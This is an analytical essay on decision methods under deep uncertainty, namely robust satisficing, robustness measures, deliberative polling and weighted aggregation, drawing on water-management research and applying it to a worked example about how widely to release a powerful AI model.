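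This happens because a threshold discards most of the information in a score. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) discusses a simplified case based on Boston's reservoirs, in which the system is adequate if it has at least a 95% chance of meeting the year's demand in full. Planners then need to know only whether the future climate falls on the wet or the dry side of one line, which is far easier to estimate than a detailed forecast. But the threshold no longer distinguishes a system at 94% from one at 60%, since both are inadequate. In the worked example, the caution group's 5 under open release and its 30 under safeguarded release both count as failures when misuse outpaces defence. If the 5 stands for a catastrophe and the 30 for a run of damaging attacks, the caution group would be unlikely to consider them equally bad.

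### Futures as voters

Mogensen and Thorstad give the fullest philosophical examination of robust satisficing. They start from the problem that a policy can be best under one estimate of the probabilities and disastrous under others that fit the evidence equally well. This is a difficulty for the philosopher John Broome's advice that policy makers who lack firm odds should estimate them as well as they can and then maximise expected value. Some rules that use many sets of probabilities have a related fault, because a single set can decide the choice even when nearly all the others favour a different option. One such rule permits any option that is best under at least one set, and another judges each option only by its most pessimistic set.

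It seems better to ask how many sets of probabilities support each option. An analyst could count the sets under which the option is best, or those under which it is good enough. RAND's researchers cite as an inspiration Starr's domain criterion, a rule from the 1960s that counts the sets under which an option is best. Under this rule, a person with no idea of the odds considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the futures, treats them all equally, and chooses the option that has the highest expected value under the largest share.

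Mogensen and Thorstad compare the assignments to voters. Under the domain criterion, each assignment casts one vote for the option it ranks highest, and the option with the most votes wins, as in plurality voting. Under robust satisficing, each assignment votes for every option whose expected value is satisfactory, as in approval voting.

In the worked example, plurality voting only reproduces the dispute. Under every assignment of probabilities, open release scores highest for the access group and holding back scores highest for the caution group, because each group has the same favourite in every future. Approval voting is more useful. The possible assignments to three futures form a triangle, with certainty about one future at each corner. With both thresholds at 40, restricted release satisfies both groups across the whole triangle. Safeguarded release fails near the corner where misuse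 is certain to outpace defence. The failing region extends from that corner one-third of the way along one side and halfway along the other, so it covers 1/3 × 1/2, or one-sixth, of the area. If the access group raises its threshold to 50, restricted release satisfies both groups only at the single point where defence is certain to keep pace.

Mogensen and Thorstad's main argument for approval voting concerns vote-splitting. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer the tax alone, so the combined policy wins. Now suppose the ballot instead lists two versions of the combined policy, one with more generous subsidies, and its supporters divide evenly between them. Under plurality voting, the tax alone now wins with 40% against 30% and 30%, though no voter has changed their mind about taxes or subsidies. Under approval voting, most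 supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so a combined policy would still win.

The economist Amartya Sen's condition α describes this kind of protection. It requires a winning option to still win if another option drops off the ballot. Approval voting meets the condition as long as each voter's standard is fixed, because the other options don't affect whether an option reaches that standard. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters even more for policies than for elections, because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like. For example, a developer could list a safeguarded release as one option, or as a dozen with different filters and prices.

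The argument also counts against common practice in robust decision making. RAND's researchers usually call a result satisfactory when its regret is small, because they want decision makers to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. It therefore depends on which other options are on the list, and adding or removing one can change which option comes out best. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer fixed thresholds for this reason. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If the Earth were inevitably about to become uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret even though the outcome would be catastrophic.

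They acknowledge that approval voting may be better than plurality voting and still be worse than some method that uses no thresholds. They regard this possibility as the biggest remaining obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

Mogensen and Thorstad's argument also doesn't address groups with opposed values. RAND's definition requires a robust strategy to perform well under "different value measures" as well as in different futures, but they set aside the part about values for simplicity and consider only uncertainty about facts. Their voters are sets of probabilities considered by one decision maker with one set of values. Nobody is wronged when such a voter loses, but a group of people that loses the vote may have to live with an outcome it finds intolerable.

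The formula for R(o) protects against this by counting a future only if every group is satisfied in it, so each group has a veto in each future. This makes it closer to a unanimity rule than to approval voting, and it is why none of the original options passes at thresholds of 70. If each group instead cast one vote per future for every option it accepted, open release, safeguarded release and holding back would tie at those thresholds with three votes each. All three of an option's votes would come from the same group.

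### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

The most serious technical objection to robust satisficing is that it assigns probabilities, even though robust decision making is meant to work without agreement on them.

An analyst who says that an option passes under "most" probability assignments needs a way to compare the sizes of sets of assignments. Starr gave all assignments equal weight, which amounts to a probability distribution over probability distributions. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that this second layer reduces to the first, because anyone with weights over the candidate odds can average them into a single set of odds. In the worked example, equal weights over the whole triangle average out to a one-in-three chance for each future. The analyst therefore ends up with a single set of odds, despite having turned to robustness because no single set deserved trust.

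Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a measure is a probability only if it ranges over possibilities of which exactly one is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin or ambiguous, even a perfect reasoner would have no precise odds, and the right response to the evidence is the whole set of probability assignments. On that view, no single assignment in the set is the correct one. The weights then measure how widely the evidence supports an option, and they can't be averaged into a belief.

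Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge weaknesses in the reply. Counting probability assignments may appeal to people only because they tacitly treat one assignment as correct. Writers on deep uncertainty also often describe the odds as unknown, which implies that correct odds exist. Most applied studies count futures instead, so R(o) is the chance of passing if all the futures are equally likely. The reply doesn't apply to these studies because exactly one future will come true, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to escape there.

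Suppose the access group's threshold in the example were 45 and the caution group's were 40. Restricted release passes if misuse outpaces defence or if defence keeps pace. Safeguarded release passes if defence keeps pace or if a rival releases an equal model. The two options tie, each passing in two futures out of three. Now suppose the analyst splits the rival's release into two futures with the same scores, one with an American rival and one with a Chinese rival. Safeguarded release then passes in three futures out of four and restricted release in only two, so the tie is broken even though nobody has learned anything new about rivals, misuse or defence.

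Applied studies make choices like this whenever they generate futures. *Evaluating the consistency of inferred multi-actor vulnerabilities to agricultural water shortages* (Hadjimichael, Quinn and Reed, 2021) compared two accounts of a drier climate in part of the Colorado River basin. In one, farmers need more irrigation water as the land dries; in the other, some lease their water rights to other users, and irrigation falls. The choice of account could bias conclusions about how robust each user was.

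Sometimes the weights make no difference. In the earlier comparison with both thresholds at 40, restricted release passed in every future where safeguarded release did, and in one more. After the access group raised its threshold to 50, the reverse was true. In both cases, the option that passes in the extra future is at least as likely to pass as the other, whatever probabilities the futures have. An analyst can check for this before relying on a count. If each option passes in a future where the other fails, the parties still have to discuss which futures are more likely.

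### Why measures of robustness disagree

R(o) is only one way to measure robustness. McPhail and colleagues show that the common measures all follow the same three steps. The analyst first decides what to record in each future: the raw result, the regret, or whether the option passed a threshold. The analyst then chooses which futures to count, perhaps all of them or only the worst. Finally, the analyst combines these values into one number, for instance by averaging them or measuring their spread. Two measures that differ at any of these steps can rank the same options differently.

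*Maximin*, the rule used in the lake study, means choosing the option whose worst result is best. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose greatest regret is smallest, and *maximax* means choosing the option with the best possible result. The table applies these rules and a plain average to the four original release options, pooling the two groups' scores in all three futures.

| Measure | Open | Safeguarded | Restricted | Holding back | Choice |
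|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score (maximax) | 95 | 80 | 75 | 90 | Open |
| Average score | 54 | 61 | 56 | 45 | Safeguarded |
| Worst score (maximin) | 5 | 30 | 40 | 5 | Restricted |
| Greatest regret (minimax regret) | 85 | 60 | 45 | 80 | Restricted |

Maximin and minimax regret both select restricted release, as the thresholds of 40 did. Its greatest regret is 45, because the access group scores 45 lower in every future than it would under open release. The package would improve on all four options in average score (67), worst score (50) and greatest regret (40).

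Unlike R(o), these measures all depend on the units each group uses. Doubling the access group's scores would make minimax regret choose safeguarded release.

To find out how much the choice of measure matters, McPhail and colleagues applied ten measures to three cases: water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary Dutch river. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both rated the same plan as the more robust of two. Maximin and minimax regret agreed on 89% to 98% of the comparisons for Lake Como and the Dutch river, but on only 46% for Adelaide. Many of Adelaide's 72 plans had a reliability of zero in their worst future, so they tied under maximin but could still be ranked by minimax regret. In the Adelaide comparisons, maximin agreed only 8% of the time with a measure of how tightly a plan's results cluster.

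The comparison does not include R(o), which McPhail and colleagues call Starr's domain criterion even though it counts satisfactory results rather than best ones. Herman, Reed and colleagues did consider threshold measures in *What Is Robustness?* (2014). They found that choices of method, including which measure to use, lead to substantially different water plans, and they recommend a measure with several thresholds so that stakeholders can get the performance they require.

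McPhail and colleagues also find that if one option beats another in every future, the measures rank the two the same way. In the worked example, this condition holds within each group, so all four measures in the table rank open release first on the access group's scores alone and holding back first on the caution group's. The measures disagree only when the analyst combines the groups. An argument about the right measure of robustness in this example would therefore be an argument about whose losses count for more, though the technical language might hide that from both groups.

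*How robust is a robust policy?*, which compares five measures of robustness on a plan for Europe's energy system, advises analysts to use more than one. This helps guard against opposed groups choosing a measure because it gives the answer they want. It won't settle the choice, because each group can still point to the measure it likes best.

### The same river, different thresholds

So far each group has had one threshold and one set of scores, but real groups are more varied. *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests* (Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues, 2020) shows this variation in the part of the Upper Colorado River basin within the state of Colorado. Hundreds of farms, cities and power plants draw water there under a legal system that supplies the holders of the oldest rights first.

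The researchers varied 14 uncertain factors, including river flows, the timing of snowmelt, demand and reservoir capacity. They drew 1,000 combinations and simulated ten 105-year river records for each, which gave 10,000 futures. They tried 100 thresholds for each user rather than asking users for them. Each threshold combined a size of shortage with a limit on how often it may occur, and the researchers calculated the share of futures in which the user stayed within that limit.

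One threshold allowed shortages of at least 10% of demand in no more than 80% of years. An irrigator with a water right of middling age met it in 16% of the futures, while another with a newer, legally weaker right met it in 60%. Location may explain part of this difference, since the first irrigator draws from a creek and the second from the main river, and a stronger right doesn't help when the creek has too little water. The first irrigator did better under a different threshold, which allowed shortages of at least 80% of demand in no more than 20% of years, meeting it in 52% of the futures.

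Changing the threshold also changed which users looked most secure. By the first standard, an irrigator with a very old right was more robust than the one with the newer right. The order reversed when shortages of 30% of demand were acceptable in no more than 30% of years, and reversed again when shortages of 80% were acceptable in no more than 10% of years. For the irrigator with the creek, the main cause of failure also changed, from the timing of snowmelt under the first threshold to the flow in dry years under the more extreme one. A threshold therefore affects which dangers people prepare for as well as which option they choose.

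Hadjimichael and colleagues conclude that a single figure for a whole sector, such as agriculture, would badly misrepresent the people in it. The same is probably true of a "caution group" in a dispute over AI. It might include both a small hospital that could not function for a week without its computers and a bank with a large security team. One threshold for both would be too low for the hospital or higher than the bank needs.

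### Who sets the thresholds

Somebody has to choose these thresholds, and a 10-point change reversed the result of the worked example. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RAND literature on what counts as a small regret, and they presume that decision makers pick their own standard. If an analyst picks it, the analyst's values determine the outcome, much as hidden weights would. AI companies already set risk thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so one party to the dispute judges what is acceptable.

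Past experience might provide a more neutral standard. Hadjimichael and colleagues marked the shortages that each water user had lived through, since these plausibly indicate what the user can tolerate. A new AI model has no comparable record, and even the water users' records did not yield a single standard. The irrigator with the creek had experienced small shortages often and severe ones occasionally, and the share of futures that passed ranged from 3% to 99% depending on which was used.

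Letting each group set its own threshold recognises that people may know best what they can bear, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate what they need. Mogensen and Thorstad leave strategic voting out of their analysis because sets of probabilities, unlike groups of people, can't vote strategically. Suppose both groups in the worked example could honestly accept 40, only the original four options are available, and each group knows all the scores. The access group can claim to need 50 and get safeguarded release, which is worth 25 to 35 points more to it than restricted release. If the caution group responds by claiming 65, safeguarded release fails everywhere, restricted release passes when defence keeps pace, and the choice returns to restricted release. If the access group then claims 55, no option passes.

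An impossible demand leaves the default in place, so the side that the default favours loses nothing by making one. The access group therefore has every reason to make such a demand if the default is open release, as does the caution group if the default is holding back.

Better options reduce the damage from overstated thresholds but don't remove the incentive to overstate them. When the package is available and the groups honestly report thresholds of 50, the package passes in every future. The access group could get plain safeguarded release by claiming to need 75, because release would then pass in two futures and the package in only one. The access group would gain 2 points in each future, and the caution group would lose 10 to 20.

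A group that asks for a very high minimum may be bluffing, or it may fear the worst case more than others do, and outsiders can't easily tell which. *How Should Diverse Stakeholder Interests Shape Evaluations of Complex Water Resources Systems* (Sunkara and colleagues, 2023) studies a project that moves water between river basins, where the donor's ecological needs compete with the recipient's need for supply. It stresses that people's attitudes to risk affect how vulnerable their preferred plans turn out to be.

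An analyst can collect the thresholds before anybody sees the scores, so that no group can calculate which threshold would make its preferred option win. But thresholds set that early are partly guesses, as early weights are, and thresholds set later may be bargaining positions. The analyst can at least publish the result for every pair of thresholds, as Hadjimichael and colleagues did for their water users. Each group could then see which of the other's demands change the choice, and ask for the reasons behind them.

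## Let the groups reason together: deliberative methods

People who have to give reasons for a demand sometimes drop it. A weight or a threshold records what a group wants when the analyst asks, but advocates of deliberation think people form many of their preferences while discussing a choice. The political theorist Jon Elster described the most ambitious version of this idea, in which politics should deal with preferences by "changing them by public debate and confrontation" until everyone agrees and no vote is needed.

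Discussion can change people's opinions substantially. In Texas, 232 people spent a weekend discussing four ways of meeting electricity demand for SWEPCO, an electricity company that wanted the public's views. Beforehand, only 149 of them had a first choice, and 69% of those preferred building new wind or solar plants. By the end, 224 had a first choice. The share preferring wind or solar had fallen to 29%, and the share preferring conservation, or using less electricity, had risen from 17% to 51%. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) report these figures in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They also found that first choices were more scattered after the weekend than before it.

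So the discussion changed minds without producing agreement. In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) considers this normal. Very few organisations decide everything by consensus (the Quakers are the standard example of one that does). He thinks a two-stage model, in which people deliberate and then vote, is more realistic.

### Deliberation with analysis

RDM includes a conversation of this kind, which its practitioners call deliberation with analysis. The parties frame the problem together. Analysts then test the options against a set of futures that includes some matching each group's expectations, so nobody has to accept the other side's view of the world before taking part. The parties look together at the conditions in which each option fails, compare what they would have to give up under each one, and revise the options or propose new ones, which the analysts test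 in turn. The parties may repeat these steps several times, and they may decide along the way that they were asking the wrong question.

A revised option often combines an initial action with a sign to watch for and a further step to take if the sign appears. In the worked example, suppose both groups have thresholds of 40 and the access group proposes safeguarded release, which falls below the caution group's threshold only when misuse outpaces defence. The groups could then agree to start with safeguarded release, track attacks that use the model, and limit access to vetted organisations if misuse starts to outpace defence. At best, this plan would score 45, 80 and 75 in the three futures for the access group and 65, 60 and 50 for the caution group, so it would meet both thresholds in every future. The caution group's 65 is optimistic, because some attacks would happen before the developer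 reacted.

The groups can accept this plan while disagreeing about how likely misuse is, but they have to agree on what would count as misuse pulling ahead and who decides that it has. The RAND researcher Robert Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, calls this approach "agree on decisions" and contrasts it with predicting the future first and then acting on the prediction. He describes a test of Sacramento's regional transport plan, which aims to improve mobility and fairness while cutting greenhouse gases by 2035. The transport plan's success depended mainly on how efficient cars become and how strongly driving costs and economic growth affect the amount people drive. Supporters and opponents could at least agree to monitor these factors.

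Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes the much larger claim that such methods "can repair the fractured conversations" among experts, decision makers and the public. But his study with Sara Turner of camps with deeply opposed outlooks was a computer demonstration with no human participants.

### Three worldviews on one lake

In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2021) imagined another town beside a clean lake. A proposed development would help some residents, harm others and pollute the water. Nobody knows where the lake's tipping point is, how much pollution the development would cause or how well the town's policies would work.

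Each resident holds one of three worldviews from the cultural theory of risk, which links people's beliefs about nature to their ideas about how society should run. Roughly, *hierarchists* trust experts and rules to keep nature within safe limits, *egalitarians* think nature is fragile, and *individualists* think it is resilient and prefer to let people trade and build freely. In the simulation, each worldview has its own goals and its own assumptions about how the lake and the economy work.

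Lempert and Turner ran a separate MORDM search for each worldview. A strategy was a rule for regulating pollution, together with a rule for training unemployed workers. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, give the form of the regulation rule. For hierarchists and individualists, the amount of regulation adjusts to conditions:

regulation = b × (current pollution − target pollution) + c × warning

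The warning indicates that pollution is nearing the tipping point. The search selects *b*, *c* and the target. Egalitarians prefer a fixed level of regulation.

Lempert and Turner next evaluated each worldview's strategies by the standards of the other two. They measured regret as the distance between a strategy's results and the nearest point on the Pareto set of the worldview used to evaluate it. They put the results in a "utopia–dystopia matrix", which shows how each strategy would turn out if each worldview were correct.

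For a simple version using the worked example, suppose the access group expects defence to keep pace with misuse, and the caution group expects misuse to outpace defence. Each column uses one group's own expectations and scores.

| Option | Regret in the access group's view | Regret in the caution group's view |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 85 |
| Safeguarded release | 15 | 60 |
| Safeguarded release with funded defences | 17 | 40 |
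| Restricted release | 45 | 25 |
| Holding back | 80 | 0 |

The table shows each group how its favourite would look if the other group were right. The groups could then look for a compromise in the middle rows, which each would regret less than the other's favourite.

Lempert and Turner used their matrix in a similar way. They designed a new rule that they expected egalitarians to find more acceptable. The town would regulate at a constant level until the development's pollution intensity fell below a threshold. Lempert and Turner then searched for strategies that did well under several worldviews, so that each group could support the same strategy for its own reasons.

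The study demonstrates a method, but its simulated residents could not bluff, form alliances or walk out. They also disagreed less sharply than the access and caution groups. The study's measures included the lake's health, total economic output and unemployment, and few people would want to worsen any of these.

The numbers are also uncertain. Schönwandt and colleagues entered the same parameters for the three worldviews and got significantly different strategies from the original study. For egalitarians, they found one strategy, while the original study had found a range. They used different software and did not know the original random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. Their checks suggested that such searches need at least 20,000 rounds, and sometimes 80,000, but both studies used 10,000. They then replaced the worldviews with 49 combinations of four values. A slight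 change in values could lead to a very different strategy, so sorting a town into three camps may hide many possible agreements and disputes.

Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, would first ask people what concerns them and then build a model to address those concerns. He thinks this is more likely to produce competent and legitimate deliberation than starting with worldviews from social theory. He also warns that a more complex model can be harder for people to use and trust.

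In *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, Linnerooth-Bayer (2021) welcomes the study but doubts that worldviews converge through discussion. She argues that people may change their minds in the meeting but typically change them back once they return to their colleagues and allies. This is a serious problem for an AI dispute, because the participants would probably represent companies or campaigns, and a campaigner who came back in favour of open release might lose that role.

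She therefore prefers a process that lets people keep their loyalties, and describes one that lasted three years in a small Italian town at risk of landslides. Researchers drew three competing accounts of the problem from 43 interviews. According to the first, overdevelopment of the mountain was to blame, and the town should have hiking trails, parks and organic gardens. According to the second, the cause was heavier rain, and the town needed concrete barriers and holding ponds. According to the third, the problem was a shortage of money, and the town should do a cost–benefit analysis, which might lead it to move a few homes. Participants chose the account closest to their own view and revised it, and each group worked with engineers and other experts on its preferred plan. The groups negotiated only after this work, and reached a compromise that combined several measures.

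Linnerooth-Bayer's institute calls such compromises "clumsy solutions", because they combine parts of plans that don't naturally belong together. According to IIASA (2016), plans that left some voices out often met so much opposition that nobody carried them out. The Italian case is better evidence than the lake case of how people who disagree will act. But all three Italian groups wanted to protect the town from landslides, and a town can both build a barrier and plant a garden, while a developer can't both publish a model's weights and keep them private.

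### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Political theorists hope, more modestly, that deliberation will make disagreements easier to settle by a vote. With three or more options, majority votes can cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, Dryzek and List (2003) argue that deliberation can promote the conditions under which a collective choice makes sense.

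One such condition is single-peaked preferences, which means that the options can be placed on a line in the same order for everyone, and each person likes options less the further they are from a favourite. List and colleagues describe how a discussion about electricity might produce such preferences. People first notice that the main trade-off is between cost and cleanliness. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner and more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still, which puts the three in order. Each person then picks a favourite and ranks the others by their distance from it. People may still disagree about which option is best, but they agree on what the choice is about. Majority votes then can't cycle, and with an odd number of voters, the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option.

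List and colleagues tested this with nine deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and put questions to panels of experts who disagree, then answer the original questions again. The nine polls covered 13 issues, and each poll had between 132 and 343 participants.

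For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the rankings of the most participants, then calculated the share of participants it fitted. The table shows the average shares.

| Issues | Share fitting one line before | Share fitting one line after |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with little public attention (Texas electricity policies, tax sharing between towns near New Haven) | 49% | 63% |
| Three with moderate attention (broader goals for Texas electricity) | 31% | 42% |
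| Three with high attention (the British monarchy, an Australian republic, New Haven's airport) | 75% | 74% |

The average increase across the 13 issues was 10 percentage points. The largest was on tax sharing near New Haven, from 52% to 80%. In an experiment within that poll, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed taxes first. Each half's change on taxes came mostly or entirely around the time it discussed taxes, which is good evidence that the discussion caused the change.

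Learning also seems to matter. On the ten issues for which the study had knowledge scores, the half of participants who were better informed at the end had moved 15 points closer to a shared line, compared with 5 points for the rest. On the three prominent issues, the better informed moved 8 points closer and the others moved 11 points further away.

Participants got better at seeing what divided them, but they did not generally come to share a favourite. Agreement on first choices rose for only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. It tended to fall most where the rankings moved closest to one line, though that relationship was weak.

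Conversation can also go wrong in ways that a rise in single-peakedness would not reveal. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues examine three common fears: that group members will drift towards the same view, that groups will move towards the nearer extreme, and that the views of dominant members will win. Across 21 deliberative polls, they found that none of these happened routinely or strongly. Fishkin is a co-author, so the study is not independent of the method's proponents. The polls also involved randomly selected citizens, with trained moderators and balanced papers. A meeting between a large AI company and a small campaign group would have none of those protections unless somebody provided them.

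### Opposite ends of the same line

The access group and the caution group already agree about what divides them. If the four original options are ordered from most to least open, the groups' favourites are at opposite ends, and each group likes options less the further they are from its favourite. Because every ranking fits this same order, the groups would score 100% on List and colleagues' measure before deliberating, and deliberation could not raise the score.

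The shared line does not produce a compromise either. The median voter's favourite option wins, but here nobody's favourite is in the middle of the line. If the access group has 51 members and the caution group has 50, open release beats every other option by one vote. If one person changes sides, holding back wins instead.

Changing a few minds could decide the outcome. Suppose that, out of a hundred people, discussion leads ten to favour safeguarded release, while 45 remain in each original group. Safeguarded release would then beat each alternative by 55 votes to 45. If the same ten people came to favour restricted release instead, it would win by the same margin. In either case, the other 90 people would not have changed their minds, and 45 of them would get their third choice out of four.

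A ten percent shift is small compared with the one in Texas. But on prominent issues, opinions in the deliberative polls moved no closer to a shared line overall, and AI is now a prominent issue too. Most people have probably thought less about technical questions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, so discussion may do more to organise opinions about those.

A shared line is not always a sign of progress, either. The package of safeguarded release with funded defences is the most promising option in the example, and it makes a deal easier. Yet if a rival releases an equal model, the caution group ranks the package above restricted release but below holding back, and no ordering of the five options fits both groups.

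Insisting on one line can also exclude reasonable views. A security researcher might rank open release first, because defenders everywhere could study the model, holding back second, and partial access last, because it would let some attackers in while keeping many defenders out. That ranking has two peaks on the openness line, so a moderator who insisted that the dispute was only about openness would make the researcher look confused. List discusses a version of this problem raised by the political theorist van Mill. A very open discussion may leave preferences too varied for a stable result, while one controlled tightly enough to guarantee stability may no longer be free and equal.

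### Citizens' forums on AI

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has begun to run deliberative polls on AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI and consumers. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists the topics, which included AI in workplaces, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build or use it. The poll covered software that makes predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots or other generative AI. The organisers compared the results with those of control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

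A second poll, in November 2025, brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft helped organise it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than guessing from their language or location.

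These summaries describe people's conclusions in words, without counting how many changed their minds. The conclusions still partly resemble the package in the worked example, because participants accepted more of what worried them once somebody added a safeguard. That kind of shift could help opposed groups, though these participants were members of the public who weren't accountable to any group.

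The companies' role in the forum raises a question about power that can't be fully settled by balancing the briefing materials. Outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked those materials for accuracy and balance. But according to Meta, the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thinks companies should not build such agents at all would have to object to the questions before answering them. The caution group would have the same problem at any forum where participants were asked only which safeguards to attach to a release.

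It is also unclear how a company would respond to results it disliked. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas" of security, privacy and safeguards. Results that support a company's existing priorities can't show whether it would change those priorities if a forum disagreed with them.

Even a clear result among participants may not hold among the wider public. In the Australian deliberative poll, the share of participants whose first choice was a republic with a president appointed by parliament rose from 21% to 64%. Voters rejected that proposal by about 55% to 45% in the country's 1999 referendum. Unlike most of the voters, the participants had spent a weekend on the subject.

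### AI as a mediator

Letting an AI system run part of the conversation is one way to bring more people into it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and equal discussion.

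In one method, each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement, then revises it after members criticise it. In experiments with a total of 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to human mediators' statements, and groups were less divided afterwards. An online citizens' assembly that reflected the make-up of the British population produced similar results.

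Those results are encouraging for ordinary political disagreements, but a statement that everybody likes can still fail to settle a decision. Both groups in the worked example could sign the sentence "Developers should make powerful models as widely available as safety allows." The access group would read it as support for open release, and the caution group as support for holding back. Asking each group which options the statement rules out can reveal this kind of disagreement. Deliberation with analysis has an advantage here because a computer can't simulate an option until somebody has specified it.

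The choice of mediator also matters. Google DeepMind develops advanced models itself, so a caution group might reasonably refuse to let its system summarise a dispute about releasing them. People also vary widely in how willing they are to trust AI with political decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. The survey was not nationally representative.

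AI may be easier to accept as an assistant to the analysts. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to turn plain descriptions of a problem into a planning model that analysts can run, and to suggest perspectives that the description had missed. This could reduce the barrier that worries Stern, since people could describe their concerns in their own words. The method worked on two hypothetical problems, a lake and an electricity market, after people checked and corrected the output over a few rounds. The lake is a standard problem with published code that ChatGPT may have seen in training, so the electricity market was the fairer test.

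McGregor (2022), in *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI*, describes software that lets people change a policy's goals and immediately see the resulting recommendations. In his forest example, the software recommends putting out every fire when it optimises for nearby homeowners, and letting every fire burn when it optimises for naturalists. Each side can learn what the other's goals would mean for the forest and look for a compromise. McGregor acknowledges that such tools don't settle who has the power to decide, and if neither side changes its position, someone still has to choose which fires to put out.

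## Some values must lose: aggregate preferences openly

When two groups want opposite things and neither will compromise, any decision disappoints at least one of them. Some people conclude that certain values must lose. A decision maker should therefore choose and announce an aggregation rule, which is a procedure that turns several groups' preferences into one ranking or choice. The losers can then see how they lost, and can challenge the rule or ask for compensation. That is much harder when the outcome came from a default or an analyst's preferred measure of robustness.

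This advice is useful only if there is a rule worth announcing. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine preferences, have looked for one since the eighteenth century. Their classic argument for a particular rule is a theorem that supports adding up weighted scores.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that society should judge outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem concerns gambles, meaning prospects whose possible outcomes have known probabilities, and it has three premises:

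- *Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.* The person's preferences fit a scale that gives every outcome a number, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average.
- *Society ranks gambles by expected utility too*, using a scale of its own.
- *If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is society.*

It follows that society's scale W must have the form

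W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + c

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individual utilities, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights and c is a constant. If society must also prefer any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

Suppose there are two groups. By the third premise, society's score for a gamble can depend only on the two groups' scores for it. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each group's score for the toss is the average of its scores for the two gambles, by the first premise. The same is true of society's score, by the second. Society's score must therefore be a weighted sum of the groups' scores plus a constant, because no other formula preserves averages.

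Anyone who wants a different rule must therefore reject one of the theorem's premises. The theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, and its conclusion can fail when they don't.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. According to Harsanyi, whether they have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on how much we know about the individuals.

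### Weighing the two groups

Suppose the three futures in the worked example are equally likely. For each release option, the table shows each group's average score, the combined score when the groups are weighted equally, and the weights on the access group for which that option wins. The access and caution groups' weights sum to one.

| Option | Access average | Caution average | Equal weights | Wins when the access group's weight is |
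|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 90 | 18.3 | 54.2 | above 0.65 |
| Safeguarded release | 75 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 0.40 to 0.65 |
| Restricted release | 45 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Holding back | 10 | 80 | 45.0 | below 0.28 |

Safeguarded release wins with equal weights, and it still wins whenever a point for the access group is worth between two-thirds of a point and about 1.9 points for the caution group. People who can't agree on an exact exchange rate might agree that it lies in that range. At equal weights, safeguarded release also wins as long as the chance that misuse outpaces defence is below 60%, however the remaining probability divides between the other two futures.

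Adding a better option widens the range of weights that favour the same choice. If the developer can also choose safeguarded release with funded defences, that package wins for any access weight between 0.23 and 0.71, and neither restricted release nor plain safeguarded release wins at any weight. At equal weights, this package has the highest combined score in each of the three futures, so the groups don't need to agree on how likely each future is.

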